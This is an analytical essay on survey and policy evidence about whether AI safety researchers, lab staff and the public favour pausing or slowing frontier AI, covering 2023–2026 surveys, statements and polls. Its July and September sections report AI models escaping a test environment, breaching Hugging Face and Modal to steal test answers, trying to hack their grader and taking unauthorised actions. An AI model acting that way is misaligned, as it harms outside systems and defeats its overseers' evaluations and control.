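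The word "or" in the statement causes a bigger problem. Berg accepted that the question could not distinguish support for a full pause from support for a dramatic slowdown. He said AE Studio wanted to know whether researchers found the current speed of progress acceptable. A supporter of Yudkowsky's ban could agree with the statement, and so could someone who only wanted each generation of models to take three years instead of one. The result is a rough upper limit on support for a halt in this sample, and the true figure could be far lower.

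Even so, this is the strongest evidence against the claim that most safety researchers held the incremental position. Most of these respondents wanted AI development to slow down, in addition to better tests and rules. They also ranked evaluations and interpretability (research into how models work internally) as the most promising technical work, so they evidently saw no conflict between studying new models and slowing their development.

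AE Studio also asked respondents to guess their colleagues' views, and the guesses were often wrong. Respondents expected their colleagues to predict AGI within five years and to see safety work as incompatible with making AI more capable, but most held neither view. If researchers can misjudge their own field on these questions, their impressions of what "most people in AI safety" want are also poor evidence.

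### When to build AGI

Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Only ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge in which Field also took part.

Field asked, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" The four options were to build ever more powerful systems as fast as possible, build AGI soon but not as fast as possible, build it "eventually, but not soon", or never build it. Three-quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", compared with 40% of academics and 29% of people in industry. Three-quarters of ten is not a whole number, so presumably only eight of the ten safety researchers answered and six chose that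 option.

The answer "eventually, but not soon" is compatible with several policies. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the world would build superintelligence safely after a halt that might last decades, so even the people who drafted it could choose this answer. A supporter of scaling policies who expects safeguards to take a long time could choose it too. Field asked about timing, and people who agree about timing may disagree about whether governments should enforce a delay.

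The survey is more useful for showing how far safety researchers differ from other AI researchers. Safety researchers' average agreement with the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI was 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry respondents. Surveys of AI researchers in general are therefore a poor substitute for surveys of safety researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Its sample was more than twenty times the size of AE Studio's but came from a different population.

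### The Summit on Existential Security

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk, surveyed the people due to attend. Fifty-nine allowed the organisers to publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

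Respondents could pick up to three of 14 areas as most in need of significantly more resources. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, picked by 15%. This low ranking does not mean that respondents thought technical research unimportant, since they may have thought it essential but already well funded. "Advocacy" could mean campaigning for audits or for a worldwide ban.

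The organisers did not ask directly about a shutdown, though one respondent wrote that they would have made a slowdown, pause or moratorium its own category and given it much more money. The nearest evidence comes from a question about types of risk, where 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the danger behind MIRI's call for a shutdown. That lean came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032.

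Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the sample. One complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent supporters of those ideas, polled them, and then presented the result as agreement among the field's leaders. This reader guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another listed five groups with distinct views that the summit's main circle did not represent: MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study interactions among multiple AI systems and institutions, and Anthropic. An attendee thought that about half of these groups were decently represented.

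An organiser accepted that the event selected for people who focus on existential risk. They thought the memos influenced the answers less than the critic supposed, because attendees soon began voting on which memos to feature and many had probably finished the survey before reading them. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that the organisers steered opinion, but not against the complaint about who was invited. Two of the five groups, MIRI and PauseAI, are the best-known advocates of a halt.

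A gap of that size could reverse almost any result. Suppose attendees make up 30% of the field, as the critic guesses, and 80% of them had rejected a shutdown in answer to a direct question. Those who rejected it would make up 24% of the field. The total share that rejects a shutdown could then be anywhere between 24% and 94%, depending on what the 70% who did not attend think.

### The missing question

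No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a substantial sample of safety researchers whether they would support a particular pause, treaty or ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying experts in the United States and China about the risks of AI and the best ways to address them. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that support for restraint extends well beyond safety specialists. But the survey covered AI researchers in general, not safety researchers specifically, and "slowing or stopping" combines two policies, as AE Studio's statement did.

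People support a practice if they think it would help in the circumstances they expect. They prefer it to a halt only if they would choose it when a halt was also available. The table shows how four imaginary researchers might answer the three questions closest to the subject.

| What the researcher wants | Pause if a model is dangerous enough? (2023) | Pause or dramatically slow now? (2024) | When to build AGI? (2025) |
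|---|---|---|---|
| A worldwide shutdown now | Agree | Agree | Eventually, but not soon |
| A shutdown, but works on evaluations because governments will not agree to one | Agree | Agree | Eventually, but not soon |
| A much slower pace, without a halt | Agree | Agree | Eventually, but not soon |
| No halt unless a test reveals a danger | Agree | Disagree | Soon, or eventually |

The first three give the same answers, although only the first campaigns for a shutdown and the third does not want one. The second resembles Karnofsky and Christiano, who in 2023 worked for one policy but would ideally have chosen another.

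A better survey would include both questions. The first could be whether respondents would prefer a halt above a stated amount of compute to continued development with compulsory testing, if the United States and China would both comply. The second could be which of the two policies campaigners should demand now, given what respondents expect governments to do. Both would need careful wording. When the research group CaML ran polls on alignment in 2026, one reader objected that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how he defined the terms. "Pause" is at least as vague, so a question that used it would need to specify what stops, where, and for how long.

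The essay *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* divides the community into two camps and argues that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is a convenient way to separate them. It describes one camp as inclined towards corporate self-regulation and voluntary commitments, without strong, legally binding standards. Many respondents in these studies do not fit that division. Schuett and colleagues' respondents overwhelmingly favoured outside audits, and most of AE Studio's respondents worked on making AI safer while wanting it to advance much more slowly.

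### Why employees may not say what they think

The same essay includes an anecdote that weakens its test. An employee of one of the top companies told the essay's author that he would have signed the 2025 statement if he had not feared the effect on his career. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, lists other reasons why staff might not take a public stand. They could lose their income or reputation, or feel that acting alone would change nothing. Foreign employees in the United States on an H-1B visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. Employees of Chinese companies might attract the government's attention.

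The proposal's remedy is a conditional pledge. Employees would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every leading company promised the same. The organisers would keep the names secret until enough people had signed. They would first survey staff to find out whether any version of the pledge was acceptable. This survey would measure something the earlier ones missed, because walking out could lose someone their job and agreeing with a statement carries no such risk. The proposal still lacks a way to check that respondents work at these companies without any risk of exposing them to their employers.

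Some employees hide their names even when making a mild request. Almost a quarter of the signatories on the copy of the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* had signed anonymously, although they were asking only for the means to slow development. Anonymity may not remove the pressure entirely. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one researcher recalled giving honest probabilities in a 2020 survey that was probably anonymous, but feeling uneasy about it for fear of making the community look weird.

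Social pressure can also keep opponents of any pause quiet, for example on a forum where many readers admire Yudkowsky. An employee who expects no halt risks nothing by saying they would welcome one. Silence is therefore poor evidence that many people privately agree with MIRI, as it claims, or that staff are content with their employers' policies.

### How much the data support

The evidence is fairly strong that most safety and governance experts favour incremental measures. Schuett and colleagues found very little opposition to evaluations, audits and similar practices, and no later study suggests that safety researchers have turned against them.

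Surveys suggest that most safety researchers supported incremental measures and that many, perhaps most, also wanted AI development to pause or slow down dramatically. They do not show that most preferred incremental measures to a halt. Only AE Studio has asked more than a hundred safety researchers whether they agreed with a statement about pausing, and most did. That was in early 2024, before any company had built a model it rated as critically dangerous, and opinions may have changed considerably since then. No survey shows majority support for the indefinite worldwide ban Yudkowsky demanded, because none has included a question about such a ban, let alone one that governments would enforce with airstrikes.

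## June to December 2026: lab staff and executives call for slower development

The last large survey to ask safety researchers about pausing took place in early 2024. In the summer and autumn of 2026, people inside the AI companies began to give their views on a slowdown unprompted. Until then, sceptics, academics and opponents of local data centres had led the campaign for one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes how co-founders and chief scientists at the leading labs took it up. They proposed different measures, and hardly any of them called for the global shutdown that Yudkowsky had demanded in 2023.

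### Anthropic asks for a brake

On 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, published *When AI builds itself*. They warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors, citing internal company figures. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark conceded that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

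Their evidence is strongest for work with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives every new model the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026.

The models were less impressive at choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and had its models suggest a next step instead. Another copy of Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. Claude had automated much of the work of running experiments, but Anthropic had not yet shown that Claude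 could direct a research programme by itself.

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but did not ask anyone to use it yet. A credible pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The parties would also have to agree on what starts and ends the pause and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly carried on could take the lead. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark thought this would achieve much less, because it would mainly change which company was in front. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

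Clark compared his position to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake in an interview with CNN, Quartz (2026) reported. A few days earlier, Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share offering, having just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. It had already withdrawn its own pledge to halt. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from Shanghai, also drew attention to the timing. A company about to sell shares may gain from making its product sound powerful, but buyers of those shares would be unlikely to welcome a pause. The proposal carried little risk for Anthropic either way, because it committed the company to nothing until its rivals had agreed.

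Favaro and Clark had asked only for the means to stop, but some readers thought they were asking for more. The Fudan commentary said Anthropic had called on the major labs to slow down or pause. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, wrote in its *Statement* (2026) that Anthropic had urged companies to consider doing so, and recalled that nobody had heeded that letter.

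### The statement of 28 July

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased research system, had escaped from a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models broke in to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. The models also got into a second company, Modal Labs. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios.

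"Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. In the short statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces in full, the signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities growing faster than anyone can understand or control. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

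The signatories made a narrow request to the government rather than to their employers. They asked it to help develop tools, and someone else would have to decide later whether to use them. The tools would apply to automated AI development, so a signatory could still oppose any limit on research by humans. The text sets no speed limit, threshold, deadline or penalty. Supporters of conditional pauses could sign it without changing their views, and so could supporters of a shutdown who regarded verification as the first step towards one.

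OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Their support must have removed much of the career risk that keeps staff from signing stronger statements, but it also makes a signature weaker evidence of independent judgement.

### What the signature counts measure

The statement had 1,134 signatures in the copy that akrolsmir saved on 28 July, and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. The signatories by then included Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, took the number of signatures from each of three companies as of the evening of 28 July and divided it by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

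| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These percentages cover everyone who works at the companies, so we can't infer from them what safety researchers think. The list on akrolsmir's copy includes well-known safety researchers such as Jan Leike, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, but also recruiters, a network engineer, a content producer and an account executive who sells to the public sector. If Anthropic employed 300 safety researchers, a hypothetical figure, the company's share would be 9.8% whether 30 or all 300 of them were among its 546 signatories.

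The other 96% of staff may have had reasons other than disagreement for not signing. Mowshowitz noticed that far more than 4% of the most senior people had signed. Anthropic's higher share may mean that its staff are more worried than OpenAI's, but Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed, which would have encouraged others to sign.

The 1.9% figure for Google seems too high. The total of 10,219 employees appears to cover only Google DeepMind, since Google as a whole employs many times that number, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, among them a security chief at Google Cloud. Removing those people from the count, or adding the rest of Google's staff to the total, would lower the share.

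### What the signatories wanted

Seventy signatories left public comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." David Clyde, who works on the first stage of training at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell wrote that the industry was trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Of the seventy, only Micah Carroll mentioned an indefinite ban, as something the world might soon want.

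Others signed hoping that nobody would ever use the tools. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, described pacing as "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that could do more harm than good if governments designed it badly. Danny Sawyer of Google shared that fear, but signed because he preferred a planned slowdown to one improvised in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller lab, worried that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted a slowdown to shift more of the industry's effort to safety, not to reduce the amount of research.

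Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". He did not say how many, and people who lobby in Washington may not meet a typical sample of engineers. The comments mostly support his claim if a pause means stopping. Gao and Clyde went further than the statement by asking for a slowdown now, but they did not ask for training to end. People who leave comments probably feel more strongly than those who only sign, and none of the 70 commenters called for a shutdown, which suggests that few of the other signatories wanted one.

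### Soares and Mowshowitz on the wording

Nate Soares of MIRI criticized the statement clause by clause, and Mowshowitz published the criticism with replies. Soares thought the text "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He disliked the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it implies that AI is a good thing that needs a little care, while he thought its potential included killing everyone. He did not believe security measures or oversight could restrain machines that were rapidly improving themselves.

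Soares objected to the words "emerging risks" because he suspected that the public would take them to mean models that escape from test environments and hack companies, while the signatories had the possible end of humanity in mind. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Because the sentence already included "may need", he saw no reason to be coy about the rest. He did appreciate the plain statement about automated research and the clear request for help.

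Mowshowitz also preferred Soares's sentence, but he thought the word "stop" would have deterred many people from signing. He considered the ambiguity deliberate and correct. He argued that campaigners could first establish that security and oversight were necessary, then show later that they were not enough. Soares had dismissed the reference to existing work on monitoring new models as an attempt to look in control, but Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House, which was already doing that work.

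Which of them is right depends on the statement's purpose. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, wrote that such letters give officials cover to act. If that was the aim, a vague text with many signatures may well be more useful than a frank one with few. Another reader expected no effect, and recalled how little influence physicists had when they signed letters against nuclear weapons. As a guide to what AI researchers believe, though, the statement has the weakness Soares identified, because readers can't tell how many of the signatories fear extinction and how many fear a wave of cyberattacks.

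### A chief scientist's warning and a resignation

Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It paused training in some environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company had previously argued that it would not need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards.

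In early September, around the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay titled "An Alien Mind". Axios quotes his judgement that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Sloan (2026) reports in *Pacing consensus* that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had agreed on shared safety standards, and that he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Pachocki had signed the July statement, which said that the world might need to buy time, but he now went well beyond it by saying that full speed would soon be irresponsible.

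Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher at Anthropic who had also signed in July, resigned on 8 September. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier in the year. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima (2026), Coxon said things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He also thought companies could not avoid trading away safety while they competed with one another and with Chinese rivals. He said many of his colleagues had begun to use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame".

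Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One, apparently the company's alignment lead, conceded that Anthropic has no clear solution for aligning such powerful systems, according to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary from the organisation's incident monitor. Two people are a tiny fraction of the staff, but they spoke against their employer's interest shortly before its share offering, and one was in a position to know whether it had a solution. Sharing Coxon's fears did not commit them to any particular policy or persuade them to leave.

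The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described its target as models whose powers exceed human capabilities. The pause would affect work companies are already doing. Because nobody has built superintelligence, legislators drafting the ban would have to decide how close to it a company may come. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence had left that question open.

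### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published a plan to slow the industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group with similar motives and greater abilities could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

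He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, lasting access like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
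2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this could break competition law, so governments would have to support it.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

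The other two steps depend on the checking that the first provides. The first step would also help with a weakness in his June proposal for legislation, which would let the government block a model's release but not its use inside the company. An evaluator based there could see dangerous work long before release. But evaluators under this step can only observe and report, so someone else needs the power to stop what they find.

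Amodei was emphatic that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and he predicted that progress would still seem fast. The arithmetic suggests a more drastic change. If models would reach a dangerous level in *T* months at the present speed, and the industry wants *g* more months, it has to slow to

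*T* ÷ (*T* + *g*)

of its present speed. The following table takes his 6 to 12 months as *T*, though he offered the figure as a worry about one kind of disaster and not as a forecast.

| Time to the dangerous level at present speed | Speed needed to gain one year | Speed needed to gain two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 20% |
| 12 months | 50% | 33% |

Anthropic reported in June that the length of task an AI system can reliably complete was doubling every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Returning to the earlier trend would slow progress on this measure to 4/7, or 57%, of its present speed. Even the mildest case in the table requires the industry to go slower than that. Progress might still seem fast to the public, but companies used to the present rate would notice a very large change.

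Amodei also wrote that he had not supported a slowdown earlier because the idea "made little sense" in 2023, when researchers could not have used the extra time. He argued that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In 2023, Belrose had made a similar argument against a pause.

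The argument is reasonable for technical research, but it leaves out the institutions that a slowdown needs. Favaro and Clark had written in June that earlier systems for verifying arms treaties took decades to build, and that the world did not have that long. Work on verification did not require better models than GPT-4, so governments could have begun it in 2023. Adopting some of that year's proposals, such as tracking large stocks of chips, would have given them a three-year start.

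### How other executives answered

Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected the responses four days after the essay appeared.

| Executive | Coordinated slowdown? | What he preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes | National safety requirements and shared measures of progress towards self-improving AI |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Yes, once the details are settled | A standards body that tests models, probably with industry funding |
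| Elon Musk, xAI | Yes | Rival companies review each new model for a week or two |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Yes, but not under the control of a few labs | Broad representation of countries, companies and academia |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No | Each company sets its own safe pace |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No | Market forces, without new laws |

Altman agreed with Amodei that pacing would not stop progress, but he expected it to slow development because safety cases and monitoring are expensive. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators. A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had gone slightly further and proposed international methods for deciding when development "should slow or stop". Musk reposted Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right".

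Zuckerberg argued that companies already have enough reason to be careful because they face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Liability works best when a court can establish who caused the damage and the company can afford to pay for it. It would do little after the kind of disaster Amodei described and nothing after human extinction. Zuckerberg was at odds with some of his senior staff, including Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Zhao had signed the July statement, in which employees of rival companies said that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone.

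Huang likewise wanted each company to pace itself until it was confident the market would appreciate what it released. He runs the company that sells most of the chips for large training runs, so a slowdown could cost him more than it would cost the labs. The supporters also had interests at stake. Common rules would spare Anthropic and OpenAI the disadvantage of slowing down alone, and Nadella was evidently uneasy about letting a few frontier labs write them. His colleague Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of building advanced AI safely but thought Anthropic increased the risks by treating Claude too much like a person.

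### China and the White House

The second of Amodei's steps would leave out China, and it could not last long without the third. Scher and colleagues had estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If the American lead is still six months and Chinese developers advance at the present American speed, American companies could slow to half speed for a year, or to a third for nine months, before losing their lead. The democracies could therefore gain some time by themselves, but probably not the two years at the upper end of Amodei's range. He proposed keeping export controls on chips to protect the lead.

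Chinese academics had been suspicious of Anthropic since June, when the Fudan commentary linked the company's call for a pause to its coming share offering. Governments made a little progress in September. During a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is also one of the first measures in MIRI's sequence of steps towards a treaty, but it does not slow AI development.

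The Trump administration responded to the calls for slower development with a voluntary accord, which the president and six AI companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting, and that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

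The accord satisfied people who had disagreed two weeks earlier. Zuckerberg could accept it because it relied on the companies' own controls, and Amodei later wrote that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord resembles the company commitments of 2023 and 2024 more than the pacing the July signatories had in mind.

### Amodei rules out a pause

In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and slow frontier AI development as a whole. Anthropic took first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

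The speed limits are the most restrictive of the five. The others mostly govern how a company checks its work, but the speed limits would prevent companies from handing the whole development of new models over to AI. In that respect they resemble a ban, although companies could still build stronger models with people in charge.

Amodei wrote in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he believed that developers could make it safe. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he wrote, it would stop. This is hard to reconcile with the company's position in June, when Favaro and Clark thought it would be good for the world to be able to pause and expected Anthropic to do so if others did. He may have meant only a long or general halt. But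 a government that heard both statements could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would support a temporary pause if China offered one.

### The proposals of 2026 beside those of 2023

| Proposal | Scope | Duration | Exceptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | All large training runs, worldwide | Indefinite | None for governments or militaries; possibly some biology | Tracking of chips; airstrikes as a last resort, even on countries outside the agreement |
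| Pause letter, March 2023 | Models more powerful than GPT-4, at every lab | At least six months | Other AI development continues | A government moratorium if the labs refuse |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development, at labs in several countries | Temporary, until agreed conditions are met | Not specified | Verification by the parties |
| Staff statement, July 2026 | Automated AI development | Not specified | Not specified | Tools that nobody has yet developed |
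| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Frontier companies in democracies, then other countries if possible | A slower pace, with no halt | Training continues | Embedded evaluators, then legislation; export controls on China |

Of these, Amodei's plan is furthest from a shutdown because it never requires training to stop. In that respect it is weaker than the letter calling for a six-month pause, which he still thinks made little sense. But that pause could have ended with nothing changed, while a law limiting the speed of development would keep binding companies. Sanders's proposal combines a pause with a ban, so it is closer to the demands of 2023.

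The 2026 calls were also narrower in scope. Yudkowsky wanted to stop every training run above a certain size, whoever ran it, while the staff and executives of 2026 worried mainly about AI that builds AI. A rule aimed at that process lets most current products improve, but compliance is harder to check than with a size limit. Instead of counting chips, inspectors would need to watch a company's daily work to judge how much of its research people still direct. The July signatories did not mention military projects, which Yudkowsky had expressly refused to exempt.

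The proposals differ most on enforcement. Favaro and Clark recognised that a country or company that cheated during a pause could take the lead. They proposed detecting cheating but did not say how the others should respond. Yudkowsky proposed destroying the cheater's data centre. Amodei would deny rivals the best chips and keep the United States ahead. His approach avoids a war, but American companies can then slow down only while they hold the lead.

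## What the public supports and whose view it takes that to be

Since the spring of 2023, polls have usually found that most Americans favour pausing or banning advanced AI. These results don't show whether people have heard of proposals for a worldwide shutdown, or what they think AI researchers want. A truck driver, for example, may support a pause to protect his job while assuming that every researcher opposes one.

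### Support for slowing AI in 2023

From May to July 2023, starting soon after the Time article, researchers questioned 1,099 American adults for the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. They recruited people online to match the census. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports majority support for several kinds of restriction.

| Proposal | Support |
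|---|---|
| Public campaigns to slow down AI development | 71.3% |
| Government regulation that slows down AI development | 71.0% |
| A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69.1% |
| A global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 64.4% |
| A ban on developing artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | 62.9% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents agreed with the global ban on large data centres, which comes close to what Yudkowsky had demanded. But the statement did not mention inspections, airstrikes or countries that refuse to join, so respondents endorsed the aim without hearing how it would be enforced.

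Only 48.9% of the same people said that AI was developing too fast, so at least 22% supported regulation to slow it down without saying that it was too fast. Some of them may have agreed with the statement because people tend to agree with survey statements. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same data, which also include a statement opposing such regulation. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.90 with the supportive statement and 3.40 with the opposing one. Consistent respondents would have averaged 8 − 4.90 = 3.10 on the opposing statement, so there was a small tendency to agree with either statement.

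Bullock and colleagues also combined four questions about harm, ranging from personal harm to human extinction, into one measure. People who saw more danger were more likely to support bans, and the measure predicted support better than age, political views or trust in AI companies did.

The arguments respondents heard seem to have had little effect on their support. Anthis and colleagues copied their question about the six-month pause from an earlier poll, which made the case for the pause. When they presented the critics' side, support fell only from 69.1% to 65.9%.

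The choice of answers offered affected poll results more. In January 2024 the polling company Verasight gave people a reason to speed AI up and a reason to slow it down, and let them choose neither side. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% leaned towards slowing down, 24% towards speeding up and 29% towards neither. It gives the sample as 1,000 in one place and 3,000 in another. By contrast, *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 72% preferred slowing down and 8% speeding up.

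### How a ban can win 63% and 21% in the same poll

Two polls from 2026 appear to contradict each other. On 9 September, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill announced by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. The bill would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

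The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development to be more cautious, had asked 1,007 likely voters about a ban on 10 and 11 June. It recruited them from online panels that people choose to join, and gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports three forced choices:

- Mandatory safety and security standards beat a ban by 66% to 21%.
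- A ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.
- Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.

The ban would have prohibited systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Support for it was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation as when it was mandatory standards. Voters can consistently prefer the ban to no regulation and mandatory standards to the ban. The following hypothetical division of 100 voters reproduces all three results to within one percentage point.

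| Voters' ranking | Number | Standards or ban? | Ban or no rules? | Standards or no rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, standards, no rules | 21 | Ban | Ban | Standards |
| Standards, ban, no rules | 42 | Standards | Ban | Standards |
| Standards, no rules, ban | 9 | Standards | No rules | Standards |
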